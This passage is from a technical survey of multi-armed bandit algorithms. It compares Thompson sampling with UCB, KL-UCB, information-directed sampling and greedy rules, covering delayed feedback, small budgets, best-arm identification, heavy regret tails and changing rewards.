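For large T, z² is close to 2 ln T, but the convergence is slow. With σ = 1, Δ = 0.5 and 10,000 rounds, the expression with z gives 55 pulls and the one with the logarithm gives 74.

The same reasoning applies if the learner draws from a distribution other than the Gaussian. Han shows that, with a suitable distribution, the number of pulls of worse arms in a typical run can grow as slowly as we like. This is consistent with the Lai–Robbins limit, which concerns the average over runs, because rare runs with very heavy losses can dominate that average.

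If two or more arms tie for best, their shares of the pulls remain random even in long runs. An arm may get 30 percent of the pulls in one long run and 70 percent in another. Han proves that the shares approach a random limit whose distribution depends only on how many arms are tied, and describes that distribution with a stochastic differential equation.

This randomness doesn't affect regret, since tied arms are equally good, but it matters to anyone estimating an arm's mean from the data. For a worse arm or a single best arm, the error in the average, multiplied by √n/σ, is approximately standard Gaussian in long runs, so the usual confidence interval works. For tied arms, the scaled error follows a different distribution, which an analyst has to simulate to get a valid interval.

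## Thompson sampling compared with other exploration rules

KL-UCB, a refined version of UCB, also reaches the Lai–Robbins limit, so the theorems alone give little reason to prefer Thompson sampling. The evidence in its favor has always come largely from experiments.

### The 2011 experiments

Chapelle and Li first compared Thompson sampling with UCB on 10 or 100 simulated arms, each of which returned success or failure. The best arm succeeded with probability 0.5, and the others all succeeded with probability 0.4 or 0.48, depending on the simulation. Averaged over 100 runs, Thompson sampling had lower regret than UCB, and its regret grew at close to the Lai–Robbins rate. The comparison was fair to UCB because they gave it a tight confidence bound, and the other bounds they tried did worse.

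An optimistic version of Thompson sampling replaces any draw below the posterior mean with the mean. In tests with ten arms, it helped only slightly, probably because the highest draw is usually above its arm's mean anyway.

The second experiment used real web pages and advertisements but simulated clicks. There were about 13,000 page views an hour, and for each one the learner chose among an average of 1,364 eligible ads. It predicted clicks with a logistic model, which it updated hourly for four days. LinUCB, a version of UCB for models with features, uses a multiple of the prediction's standard deviation as its bonus.

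| Rule | Setting | Regret in click rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | Posterior width × 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 4.45, 3.72, 3.81 |
| LinUCB | Bonus of 0.5, 1, 2 standard deviations | 4.99, 4.22, 4.14 |
| Epsilon-greedy | ε = 0.005, 0.01, 0.02 | 5.05, 4.98, 5.22 |
| Greedy | | 5.00 |
| Random | | 31.95 |

Most of the improvement over random choice came from using a model, since even the greedy rule cut regret from 32 percent to 5 percent. Chapelle and Li suggest that the changing mix of pages and visitors produced some exploration even under the greedy rule. The simulated clicks followed the same kind of logistic model that the algorithms were fitting, and real clicks may not.

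The third experiment used real clicks. In June 2009, Yahoo showed a random fraction of visitors a news article picked at random from a pool of about 20, and recorded 34 million such visits. To test a rule on these records, one keeps only the visits where the rule would have chosen the article that Yahoo showed. Because Yahoo picked articles at random, these visits are a fair sample. UCB did well when the learner received results after 10 minutes, but its click rate fell sharply with longer delays. With a delay of an hour, Thompson sampling was significantly better than the other rules.

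### Delayed and batched results

Chapelle and Li measured the effect of delay in another simulation, with ten items and a million rounds. A new item replaced one of the ten about once every thousand rounds, and the learner received its results in batches.

| Rounds between updates | 1 | 100 | 316 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret of UCB | 24,145 | 37,141 | 77,687 | 226,220 |
| Regret of Thompson sampling | 9,105 | 11,550 | 21,594 | 59,256 |

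The items had success rates drawn from a Beta(4, 4) distribution, so choosing at random would lose about 250,000 successes. UCB with updates every thousand rounds was therefore hardly better than random choice.

The reason is that UCB is deterministic. Until new results arrive, its choice can change only through small changes in the bonus as the rounds go by. Suppose arm A has had one success, arm B has had one failure, and the next results are 90 rounds away. UCB1 pulls A all 90 times. Thompson sampling makes a new draw in each round and pulls B with probability 1/6, so it pulls A about 75 times and B about 15 times. The next batch of results then gives information about both arms. In the simulation, a new item has the highest upper confidence bound because it hasn't been tried. UCB probably chose each new item for a whole batch of a thousand rounds, by which time another had usually arrived.

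Delay explains only part of the difference between the two rules. UCB already had 2.65 times the regret of Thompson sampling when results arrived immediately, and the ratio rose to 3.82 at the longest delay. UCB's problem is also partly avoidable, because the bonus depends on the number of pulls, which the learner knows before the results arrive. The learner can therefore reduce an arm's bonus as soon as it pulls that arm, and move on to others.

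Theorists later proved that Thompson sampling tolerates delays without modification. Wu and Wager (2022), in *Thompson Sampling with Unrestricted Delays*, let the learner update its posterior whenever a result happens to arrive. Write d<sub>i</sub>(q) for the number of rounds within which a fraction q of arm i's results arrive. For two arms with a fixed gap, regret is at most of order

$$\left(\frac{1}{q_1}+\frac{1}{q_2}\right)\ln T+d_1(q_1)+d_2(q_2),$$

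for any choice of q<sub>1</sub> and q<sub>2</sub>. If half of each arm's results arrive within 20 rounds, this is 4 ln T + 40, even if many of the others never arrive. The constants in the full theorem grow quickly as the gap shrinks, so it says little about arms that are nearly equal.

In simulations with six kinds of delay, Wu and Wager found that Thompson sampling often beat versions of UCB they had adapted to each kind. The theory is less favorable to Thompson sampling when there are many arms. Its proven bound on the extra regret from delay grows in proportion to the number of arms, while the bound for successive elimination, which drops arms as they fall behind, grows only with the logarithm of that number.

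*Impatient Bandits* (2025) studies recommendations whose full effect takes a long time to appear. Early signs of that effect can make up for some of the delay. Without them, the paper's regret bound for a batch shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of recommendations old enough to have complete results. If 3,000 of 10,000 recommendations are still pending, the bound is about 20 percent higher than it would be with no delay. Informative early signs narrow this gap.

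### UCB and KL-UCB

UCB requires the user to choose the size of its exploration bonus, and the textbook choice is often too large. UCB1 keeps pulling a worse arm until that arm's bonus shrinks to about the gap Δ between its mean and the best arm's, which takes about 2 ln T/Δ² pulls. With means of 0.9 and 0.8, that is 200 ln T pulls, or nine times the Lai–Robbins minimum.

KL-UCB removes most of this waste by using the Kullback–Leibler divergence in place of the square-root bonus. For an arm with average m after n pulls, its upper confidence bound is the largest q that satisfies

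$$n\,\mathrm{kl}(m,q)\le\ln t+c\ln\ln t,$$

where t is the round and c is a constant. This takes into account that rewards are less noisy when the success rate is close to 0 or 1. If an arm has succeeded in 10 of 100 pulls by round 10,000, UCB1 still considers a success rate of 0.53 plausible, while KL-UCB with c = 0 stops at 0.27.

The best width depends on the problem. In the advertising experiment, LinUCB's regret fell as its bonus grew from half a standard deviation to two. *A Unified Optimism-Agnostic Framework for Linear Bandits over Spherical Action Sets* (2026) reports the opposite in a simulated linear bandit with 100,000 rounds. A version of UCB with a width of 1 had almost the same regret as Thompson sampling, and widening it to 2.56, the value given by its horizon-dependent formula, raised regret. A well-tuned UCB can therefore match Thompson sampling, but the user may not know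 the right width in advance, whereas Thompson sampling has a default width, that of the posterior.

UCB is preferable when choices must be repeatable, because it makes the same choices given the same results if it breaks ties by a fixed rule. *Influence branching for learning to solve mixed-integer programs online* (2025) uses bandit rules to choose how to solve a series of optimization problems. It notes that the results of UCB2, a deterministic variant of UCB, are reproducible, while those of Thompson sampling must be averaged over many runs. Storing the random seed makes a single Thompson sampling run repeatable, but a different seed may give a different answer.

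Randomness also affects later analysis of the data. Thompson sampling's problem with confidence intervals for tied arms doesn't arise with UCB-type rules, because their pull counts become predictable in long runs, as Han notes. *Stable Thompson Sampling* (2025) cites a proof that when Thompson sampling chooses between two equally good success-or-failure arms, the distribution of the first arm's share of the pulls approaches a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. One of the two arms therefore gets less than a tenth of the pulls in about one long run in five. The paper proposes widening the posterior, which makes the shares more predictable but adds exploration.

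### Arms that reveal more than they earn

UCB and Thompson sampling never pull an arm that is known to be suboptimal, even if pulling it would reveal a lot about the other arms. *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) gives an example with arms numbered 0 to K. One arm θ, equally likely to be any of arms 1 to K, always pays 1, and the others in that range pay nothing. Arm 0 pays 1/(2θ), so it is never the best arm, but pulling it once reveals θ.

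Arm 0 never gives a reward above 1/2, so it is never the best arm, but pulling it once reveals θ, the index of the best arm. A reward of 0.05, for instance, means that arm 10 is best. Thompson sampling never pulls arm 0 and instead tries the other arms one at a time. With 100 other arms, it loses 49.5 units of reward on average before it finds the best one. A learner that pulls arm 0 first loses about 0.97 on that pull and nothing afterward.

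Information-directed sampling (IDS) is Russo and Van Roy's solution to this problem. In each round, it works out the expected regret Δ(a) of every arm a and the expected information gain g(a) about which arm is best. It then chooses the probabilities π that minimize the information ratio,

$$\frac{\left(\sum_a\pi(a)\Delta(a)\right)^2}{\sum_a\pi(a)g(a)}.$$

This ratio also bounded the regret of Thompson sampling, but IDS minimizes it instead of using probability matching. In the example with 100 arms, the ratio in the first round is about 0.2 for arm 0 and 17.5 for Thompson sampling. IDS never needs to randomize among more than two arms to minimize the ratio.

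Suppose exactly one of 1,024 features has any value, and an arm can include any set of features and gives a reward equal to the average of their values. The best arm contains only the valuable feature, so Thompson sampling tests features one at a time and may need about a thousand pulls. Information-directed sampling (IDS) includes half of the remaining candidates in each pull and finds the feature in ten pulls. The example is artificial, but Thompson sampling has the same disadvantage whenever a learner can test several possibilities at once.

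Russo and Van Roy also found that IDS had lower regret than Thompson sampling in simulations of ordinary bandits, where no arm is informative about another. But IDS requires more computation, because it needs the information gain for each arm in every round. It also depends on the model more than Thompson sampling does, because the model determines how informative each arm appears to be.

### A 2026 benchmark

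The 2011 experiments compared Thompson sampling with few alternatives. Zhou and colleagues compared thirteen standard rules with their own on bandits with two and five arms, where each pull either succeeds or fails. They drew 100 sets of success rates for each setting and ran every rule 5,000 times on each set. The table gives some of the results for success rates drawn from a uniform distribution and 600 rounds per arm.

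| Rule | Regret, 2 arms | Regret, 5 arms | Computing time, 5 arms (seconds per 5,000 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularized greedy | 4.11 | 17.2 | 9.3 |
| IDS | 4.75 | 19.5 | 37,062 |
| Thompson sampling | 6.04 | 24.1 | 8.4 |
| KL-UCB | 10.6 | 47.0 | 55.9 |
| Epsilon-greedy, shrinking ε | 18.6 | 90.6 | 3.0 |
| UCB1 | 21.4 | 114 | 3.1 |
| Greedy | 42.5 | 132 | 2.8 |

Thompson sampling still beats both UCB rules by a wide margin, but information-directed sampling (IDS) had about 20 percent less regret than Thompson sampling. IDS takes about 2.5 milliseconds to compute each choice, which hardly matters if each pull takes a second.

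KL-UCB's result depends partly on tuning. Zhou and colleagues set c to 3, which at round 3,000 adds 6.2 to a ln t of 8.0 and makes the exploration term almost twice as large as it would be with c = 0. Epsilon-greedy's result also depends on its setting. When the success rates of five arms clustered around one third, random pulls added less regret, and a fixed ε of 0.1 gave a regret of 73.5, compared with 85.1 for KL-UCB and 46.7 for Thompson sampling.

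The best rule in the table, regularized greedy, never explores deliberately. After one pull of each arm, it always pulls the arm with the highest

$$\frac{S_i+\alpha}{N_i+\beta},$$

where S<sub>i</sub> is the arm's number of successes and N<sub>i</sub> its number of pulls. Since α/β is higher than the best arm's success rate, every arm starts with a flattering score and needs a fair number of failures before the learner abandons it. Larger values of α and β make it less likely that the learner settles on a worse arm, but they also make it spend longer on arms that it will eventually drop. The first cost falls exponentially with the strength of the regularization and the second rises steadily, so a moderate strength is enough. The rule sets that strength from the horizon and its current estimates of the success rates.

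Regularized greedy beat the best of the thirteen standard rules in all 24 settings, by 13.5 percent on average. However, the results are averages, which don't show how bad the worst runs were, and a greedy rule can still settle permanently on a worse arm. Feedback also arrived immediately in every test. With delayed feedback, the rule would repeat its choice just as UCB does, because it is deterministic except for ties.

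### Greedy choice with many arms

Even the plain greedy rule does well when there are many arms. Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues (2020), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms*, put the threshold at about √T arms for T rounds, which is 100 arms for 10,000 rounds and 22 for 500.

If the success rates of K arms are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about Kδ of them are within δ of 1. For small δ, each of these arms has at least a one in five chance that its running average never falls below 1 − 2δ. If even one arm's average stays above that level, the greedy rule cannot settle on an arm with a lower average, so it eventually loses at most about 3δ per round. Such an arm almost certainly exists once Kδ is a modest multiple of ln T. The total loss from settling on an imperfect arm is therefore of order T ln T/K, and the loss from trying all the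 arms is of order K. With about √T arms, both losses are of order √T, up to logarithms, and no rule can do better than order √T.

When there are many arms, the greedy rule may well drop the best one after an unlucky start, but another arm that is nearly as good takes its place. Bayati and colleagues call this free exploration. Rules that explore deliberately use pulls to tell these arms apart, for little gain. If there are far more than √T arms, where T is the total number of pulls, trying each one uses up too many of them, and it's better to pick a random subset and ignore the rest. In their simulations, using a subset helped Thompson sampling and UCB as well as the greedy rule.

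In an 8,000-round test with features from a letter-recognition dataset, the greedy rule on a random subset of 300 arms had the lowest average regret. Thompson sampling on a subset had somewhat higher regret but varied less between runs. With only eight arms, the greedy rule did much worse.

*Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) reports regret for both cases. With 20 arms and 50,000 rounds, the greedy rule had a regret of 1,056 and Thompson sampling 102. With 400 arms and 5,000 rounds, Thompson sampling had a regret of 444, compared with 398 for a randomized variant of the greedy rule that performs almost identically to the greedy rule in that setting. The worse choice therefore had about ten times the regret in the first case and about 12 percent more in the second, so Thompson sampling is safer for someone who is unsure which case applies. UCB1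 is a poor choice with many arms, as its regret was roughly ten times that of the other rules.

The greedy rule also works well only when good arms are common. As Overman and Bayati made success rates near 1 rarer, the rule's regret with 50 arms rose from 43 to 389.

An informative prior for each arm can again change which rule performs best. With 2,000 arms and 50,000 rounds, Overman and Bayati gave each arm a prior worth four observations. The prior's mean was the arm's true success rate plus an error with a standard deviation of 0.3. A greedy rule that used posterior means and skipped the initial pull of every arm had a regret of 177, compared with 1,166 for Thompson sampling with the same prior. Even a noisy prior ranks some good arms near the top, and a few pulls are enough to identify the bad ones among them. With only 20 arms, a randomized version of this greedy rule had a regret of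 588, compared with 123 for Thompson sampling, because there were too few good arms to make up for errors in the prior.

### Choosing a rule

A trial can compare two rules directly with fewer pulls than two separate runs would need. *Design Experiments to Compare Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms* (2026) describes a design that runs one rule and stores its rewards, then lets the second rule reuse a stored reward whenever it chooses an arm that still has one. Comparing UCB1 with Thompson sampling for T rounds each, on arms with means of 0.7 and 0.3, took only slightly more than T real pulls instead of 2T.

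| Situation | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Results arrive late or in batches | Thompson sampling | It spreads its pulls while results are pending |
| Far fewer than √T arms, immediate results | Thompson sampling or regularized greedy | Plain greedy too often settles on a worse arm |
| √T arms or more, many of them good | Greedy on a random subset of about √T arms | Another good arm replaces one dropped by mistake |
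| Many arms and a prior that ranks them roughly right | Greedy on posterior means | It skips most of the bad arms |
| Few arms and a doubtful prior | Thompson sampling with a weak prior | The data soon outweigh the prior |
| The same data must lead to the same choice | KL-UCB | It is deterministic and needs less exploration than UCB1 |
| Some arms reveal a lot about others | IDS | Thompson sampling never pulls an arm that cannot be best |

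## When the regret guarantees do not help

The regret theorems for Thompson sampling describe average losses over many rounds with constant success rates. They are little help when the budget is small, when the learner wants to identify the best arm rather than collect rewards, when one very bad run would be unacceptable, or when the success rates change.

### Small budgets

Suppose a learner has 20 arms and 1,000 pulls. One arm succeeds 10 percent of the time and the other 19 succeed 5 percent of the time. The divergence between a worse arm and the best one is

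$$\mathrm{kl}(0.05,\,0.10)=0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.10}+0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.90}\approx 0.0167.$$

Since ln 1,000 is about 6.91, the Lai–Robbins rate is 6.91/0.0167, or about 413 pulls for each worse arm. For all 19 that comes to about 7,900 pulls, nearly eight times the budget. The theorem holds in the limit of large T, but it doesn't describe a horizon of 1,000.

The Bayesian bound √(KHT/2) is no more useful. If every arm is equally likely to be the best, the entropy H is ln 20, or about 3.00, and the bound is

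$$\sqrt{\frac{20\times 3.00\times 1{,}000}{2}}\approx 173$$

lost successes. But a learner that never pulled the best arm would lose only 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, and one that chose at random would lose 47.5. Every possible rule satisfies the bound, so it can't help anyone choose between them.

A finer approximation doesn't change this. With the noise variance of an arm that succeeds 5 percent of the time, Han's formula for the typical number of pulls gives about 181 pulls for each worse arm and 3,400 in total.

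Rough guesses for the success rates are enough to check for this problem in advance. If the Lai–Robbins pulls add up to more than T, or the regret bound exceeds the largest possible loss, the horizon is too short for the theorem to help. In this example, the pulls first fit within the horizon at about 10,500 rounds, and the Bayesian bound drops below the largest possible loss at about 12,000. With only four arms, 1,000 rounds would still be too few, because the three worse arms would need 1,240 pulls. A bigger gap helps much more. If the best arm succeeded 30 percent of the time, each worse arm would need about 34 pulls, or about 650 in all for the original set of arms.

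The difficulty comes as much from the problem as from the theorems. If the learner pulls each arm 50 times, the best arm averages 5 successes and each of the others averages 2.5. But the highest count among the other 19 arms is typically 5 or 6, so the best arm finishes strictly ahead only about 30 percent of the time.

An informative prior helps a lot here. A uniform prior has a mean of 0.5, about ten times the typical success rate. After 20 pulls and one success, an arm's posterior mean is still 0.09, and giving every arm 20 pulls uses 400 of the 1,000 available. A Beta(1, 19) prior starts with a mean of 0.05, and a single success nearly doubles it, so a promising arm stands out much sooner.

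Past results may even favor a particular arm. If they imply a 90 percent chance that it is the best, always pulling it loses an average of 5 successes. If the other arms share the remaining 10 percent equally, the Bayesian bound with that prior is still 79. For budgets this small, a simulation at the real horizon with plausible success rates is a better guide than any of these bounds.

### Naming the best arm

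In some problems, rewards lost during testing don't matter. An engineer comparing aircraft designs on a slow simulator wants to pick the best design at the end, and a bad simulation result does no more harm than a good one. This task is called best-arm identification. The learner may have a fixed number of pulls or may continue until it reaches a chosen level of confidence.

Thompson sampling is slow to identify the best arm because it rarely tests the alternatives once it favors one arm. If that arm has a 95 percent posterior probability of being best, Thompson sampling pulls a different arm about once in 20 rounds. At 99 percent, it does so about once in 100.

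A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Take two arms, and let q be the posterior probability that the favorite is not the best. After n pulls of the rival, q is roughly e<sup>−cn</sup> for some constant c, provided the learner already knows the favorite's success rate well. Thompson sampling pulls the rival with probability q, so

$$\frac{dn}{dt}\approx e^{-cn},\qquad n\approx\frac{\ln(ct)}{c},\qquad q\approx\frac{1}{ct}.$$

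Reducing q to a tenth of its value therefore takes ten times as many rounds. Identification is slow because the rival gets only a logarithmic number of pulls, which is also what keeps regret low. If the rival got a fixed share of the pulls instead, n would grow in proportion to t and q would fall exponentially.

Russo (2016), in *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification*, proved that Thompson sampling's posterior converges only at a polynomial rate and proposed a small change that makes the rate exponential. Top-two Thompson sampling has one setting, β, which is usually 1/2. Each round goes as follows:

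```
draw a value for every arm from its posterior
let I be the arm with the highest draw
with probability β, pull I
otherwise, redraw all the values until some other arm J is highest, and pull J
```

Suppose three arms have posterior probabilities of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 of being the best. Thompson sampling pulls them with those probabilities. The top-two version with β = 1/2 pulls them with probabilities of about 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, so about half the pulls go to the second and third arms, and most of those go to the second.

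Redrawing takes longer as one arm becomes more likely to be the best. When that probability is 0.999, finding a different arm takes about 1,000 redraws on average. Russo also gives a version that avoids redrawing by calculating each arm's probability of being best and tossing a coin between the top two. With independent arms, each probability is the one-dimensional integral given earlier for probability matching.

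The exponential rate depends on how the learner divides its pulls. Write ψ<sub>i</sub> for the long-run share that goes to arm i, and θ*<sub>i</sub> for its true parameter. The posterior probability that some other arm is best falls roughly as e<sup>−nΓ</sup> after n pulls in total, where

$$\Gamma=\min_{\theta}\sum_i\psi_i\,d(\theta^*_i,\theta_i).$$

The minimum is over all parameters θ that would make a different arm the best, and d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two reward distributions. Γ measures how strong the evidence is against the most plausible false alternative. A good division of pulls among the arms maximizes Γ.

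Russo proved that top-two sampling gives the best arm a share β of the pulls in the long run and divides the rest among the other arms optimally for that β. With β = 1/2, Γ is at least half the largest value any rule can achieve, so in the long run the learner needs at most twice as many pulls as the best rule. The proof requires a prior with a bounded parameter range and a density that is bounded and stays above zero throughout it, which excludes Gaussian priors.

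For Gaussian rewards with variance σ², the contribution of each rival has a simple form. The most plausible alternative in which rival i is best gives it the same mean as the favorite, and the corresponding exponent is

$$\Gamma_i=\frac{\Delta_i^2}{2\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{1}{1/\beta+1/\psi_i}.$$

The smallest Γ<sub>i</sub> determines the rate, so pulls spent on an obviously bad arm are mostly wasted, which is why top-two sampling usually beats testing every arm equally. But if all the rivals are equally bad, there is no such arm to neglect. With 20 arms, 19 of them equally bad, the last fraction is 1/40 both for β = 1/2 and for equal testing. The best setting, β ≈ 0.19, would need about 28 percent fewer pulls.

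In an experiment with success rates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, Russo measured how many pulls each rule needed to reach a given posterior confidence that some arm was best. Thompson sampling needed over 60 percent more pulls than its top-two version to reach 95 percent confidence and over 250 percent more to reach 99 percent. Equal testing needed more than twice as many pulls as the top-two rules. By the time the top-two rules reached 99.9 percent, they had used about half their pulls on the best arm and most of the rest on the arm with a rate of 0.4, which is the hardest to rule out.

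The exponential rate is also a long-run result, and it helps little with the small budget above. With one arm at 10 percent, 19 at 5 percent and β = 1/2, Γ is about 0.0004. Even if the exponential rate held from the first pull, 1,000 pulls would cut the probability of error by a factor of only about 1.5. Russo quotes the statistician Herman Chernoff, who wrote in 1975 that the large-sample approach to designing experiments is "very coarse for moderate sample size problems". But unlike the methods Chernoff was discussing, top-two sampling doesn't use large-sample formulas to choose its pulls, so errors in those formulas don't distort its choices.

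A learner whose posterior confidence has stalled while nearly all its pulls go to one arm should consider switching to top-two sampling. The price is linear regret, because about half the pulls go to worse arms for as long as the test continues. With two arms and a gap of 0.05, that is about 25 lost successes per 1,000 rounds. (A search that stops at its first success has a different goal again.)

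### Rare disasters

Two rules can have the same average regret even though one of them occasionally has a disastrous run. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, studied algorithms whose average regret matches the Lai–Robbins limit, including Thompson sampling and KL-UCB. For Gaussian rewards and many other continuous ones, they proved that

$$\Pr[R>x]\approx\frac{1}{x},$$

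where R is the regret of a single run and x lies between a small power of T and a fixed fraction of T. The approximation gives the right power of x but not the constant.

Average regret is the integral of this probability over x, and the integral of 1/x is a logarithm. The tail is therefore about as heavy as it can be while average regret stays logarithmic. The average of R², which is more sensitive to bad runs, grows almost as fast as T.

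The bad runs of Thompson sampling come from early failures of the best arm. Suppose there are two success-or-failure arms, where the best succeeds 90 percent of the time and the learner already knows that the other succeeds 80 percent of the time. If the best arm fails on its first k tries, the learner waits 5<sup>k+1</sup> rounds on average before trying it again, by the same calculation as in the proof of the logarithmic bound.

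| Straight failures at the start | Probability | Average wait in rounds | Successes lost while waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 125 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 625 | 62.5 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 3,125 | 312.5 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 15,625 | 1,562.5 |

Each extra failure makes the accident ten times rarer but the wait five times longer. The probability of a wait longer than x therefore falls roughly as x<sup>−1.43</sup>, where 1.43 is ln 10/ln 5. Fan and Glynn's general formula for success-or-failure rewards gives the same exponent,

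$$\frac{\ln(1-\mu_1)}{\ln(1-\mu_2)},$$

where μ<sub>1</sub> and μ<sub>2</sub> are the two highest success rates. The tail is lighter than 1/x, but the exponent approaches 1 as the two rates approach each other. With rates of 0.5 and 0.4 it is 1.36, and Fan and Glynn's simulations of KL-UCB over 5,000 rounds agreed with this value.

Overestimating a worse arm is much less dangerous. The learner keeps pulling that arm, so a large loss would require lucky rewards to continue for a large share of the run. The probability of that falls exponentially with the run's length.

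In *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, Panda and Agrawal (2026) extended the analysis to rewards that don't follow a standard family of distributions. They proved an upper bound on the regret tail for a generalized version of KL-UCB. This bound matches Fan and Glynn's lower bound when rewards can take only finitely many values, such as ratings from one to five.

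The tail of the regret distribution gets heavier if the learner's model understates the noise. For KL-UCB with Gaussian rewards, Fan and Glynn showed that the tail exponent is the assumed variance divided by the true variance. If the true variance is twice the assumed one, the exponent drops to 1/2 and average regret grows at a rate of nearly √T or faster.

Streaks in the rewards have a similar effect, because a bad start is more likely when one failure makes the next more likely. In one of Fan and Glynn's examples, the best arm succeeds 80 percent of the time overall, but its success rate is 87.5 percent after a success and 50 percent after a failure. With a gap of 0.1, the exponent is 0.58, compared with 1.34 for independent rewards.

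A small simulation can easily miss a rare string of early failures for the best arm. If this happens once in 10,000 runs, it has about a 1 percent chance of appearing in 100 runs. Comparing the mean regret with the median and the worst few runs helps only if there are enough runs for such a string to occur. Otherwise it is better to start a few runs deliberately with those failures and see how long the learner takes to recover.

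More exploration reduces the risk. Fan and Glynn divide the divergence in KL-UCB by 1 + b, which widens its confidence bounds. For a correct reward model, this multiplies both the long-run average regret and the tail exponent by 1 + b. With Gaussian rewards, average regret also stays logarithmic if the true noise variance is up to 1 + b times the assumed variance.

For Thompson sampling, the natural equivalent is to divide the success and failure counts by 1 + b before each draw. Fan and Glynn's theorem doesn't cover this version, but the calculation for straight failures still applies. With b = 1, the average wait after four failures is 5³ = 125 rounds instead of 3,125, but the algorithm pulls the worse arm about twice as often. At 10,000 rounds, the Lai–Robbins figure for this pair of arms is a regret of about 21, so the change would mean roughly 21 fewer successes per run. That seems a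 small loss if a single bad run would do serious harm.

Even so, the probability of losing a fixed fraction of the possible reward falls only as a power of T. Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2022), in *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-tailed Risk*, proved that every rule with logarithmic average regret on each fixed problem has this weakness. They also designed a rule without it, which explores more than UCB early on and less near the end. For two arms, this rule's probability of such a loss falls exponentially in √T. But the rule does not guarantee logarithmic regret, and the bound on its average regret is of order √(T ln T).

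*Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, 2023) considers intermediate rules, whose average regret on a fixed problem is of order T<sup>b</sup>, ignoring logarithms, for some b between 0 and 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the lowest achievable probability of a regret above x is about e<sup>−T<sup>b</sup></sup> if the learner knows the horizon and about e<sup>−x<sup>b</sup></sup> if it doesn't. For b = 1/4, T = 10,000 and x = 100, the exponents are −10 and about −3.2. A learner with a fixed budget knows its horizon, so it can achieve the lower probability.

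### Rewards that change

If an arm's success rate changes, the posterior still weights old results as much as new ones, so it adjusts slowly when the learner already has a lot of data.

Suppose arm A has had 160 successes and 40 failures, so its posterior is Beta(161, 41) with a mean of about 0.8. The learner knows that arm B succeeds half the time. A's success rate now drops to 0.2. After m more pulls of A, its posterior mean is on average

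$$\frac{161+0.2m}{202+m},$$

which reaches 0.5 at m = 200. The learner therefore needs about as many new results as it had old ones before it is as likely to pull B as A. Each pull of A in the meantime loses 0.3 successes, or about 60 in total. Because the draws vary, Thompson sampling starts switching a little earlier, but after 150 pulls it still chooses B only about 5 percent of the time.

An improvement in a neglected arm is a worse problem, because the learner may never see it. Suppose arm C has had 40 successes and 160 failures, and its success rate then rises from 0.2 to 0.8, while arm B still succeeds half the time. A draw from C's posterior has about a 1 in 10<sup>18</sup> chance of exceeding 0.5, so the learner will not pull C again in any realistic run.

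Discounting solves this by shrinking the old counts. *Taming Non-stationary Bandits* (Raj and Kalyani, 2017) proposes a version in which the learner multiplies every arm's success count S and failure count F by a factor γ slightly below 1 each round, then adds the new result to the pulled arm's counts. With a uniform prior, it still draws from Beta(S + 1, F + 1). This scaling leaves S/(S + F) unchanged but widens the distribution, so a neglected arm keeps roughly the same mean while its chance of a high draw rises.

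Discounting every arm is important. Raj and Kalyani point out that an earlier method, Dynamic Thompson Sampling, discounts only the arm the learner pulls. If the favorite arm's success rate doesn't change, the learner may miss an improvement in another arm, as happens with arm C.

With γ = 0.99, a result loses half its weight in 69 rounds, and the counts of all arms together can't exceed 100. If the learner had discounted A's 200 results from the start, A's posterior mean would reach 0.5 about 62 pulls after the drop. Arm C's counts of 40 and 160 shrink to 2 and 8 after about 300 rounds. A draw then exceeds 0.5 about 3 percent of the time, and 11 percent of the time by round 367.

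A sliding window discards old results more abruptly. The learner calculates each posterior from only the last τ rounds, so an arm it has not pulled for τ rounds returns to the prior. With τ = 100, A's posterior mean reaches 0.5 after 50 pulls, when half the results in the window are new. C returns to the uniform prior after at most 100 rounds without a pull, and its draw then exceeds 0.5 half the time.

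| Memory | Pulls until A's posterior mean reaches 0.5 | Rounds until the learner is likely to try C again |
|---|---|---|
| All results | 200 | Practically never |
| Discount factor of 0.99 | About 62 | About 300 |
| Last 100 rounds | 50 | About 100 |

Gaussian versions work in the same way. *Discounted Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2023) gives each arm a standard deviation of one over the square root of its discounted number of pulls. It caps this value because rewards lie between 0 and 1, so very wide draws would have little to do with an arm's actual mean.

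A learner that forgets old results must keep retesting arms it has already rejected, even if no arm's success rate ever changes. With 20 arms and a window of 100, each neglected arm returns to the uniform prior about once per window. If the favorite succeeds 80 percent of the time, nearly a fifth of all pulls go to these tests, and the share is higher if the favorite succeeds less often. Forgetting also makes the small-budget problem worse, because a window of 100 leaves only five results per arm if the pulls are spread evenly.

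The best window depends on how often the rewards change. Fiandri, Metelli and Trovò (2024), in *Sliding-Window Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Settings*, corrected an earlier analysis and proved that the expected number of pulls of an arm while it is not the best is at most of order

$$|F_\tau|+\frac{T\ln\tau}{\Delta_\tau^2\,\tau}.$$

F<sub>τ</sub> contains the rounds in which the window may be misleading, because the current best arm's lowest success rate in the window is no higher than some other arm's highest. In all other rounds, the best arm's lowest rate is above every other arm's highest, and Δ<sub>τ</sub> is the smallest gap between them. A longer window increases the first term and reduces the second.

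If the success rates change abruptly M times, each change can spoil at most about τ rounds, so the first term is at most Mτ. For 10,000 rounds, four changes and a gap of 0.3, the two terms are equal at a window of about 410 rounds. With 40 changes, they are equal at about 115 rounds, but their sum is then about 9,200, nearly the whole horizon, so the bound is again too loose to be useful. The theorem leaves out a constant factor, so these windows are only starting points for a simulation.

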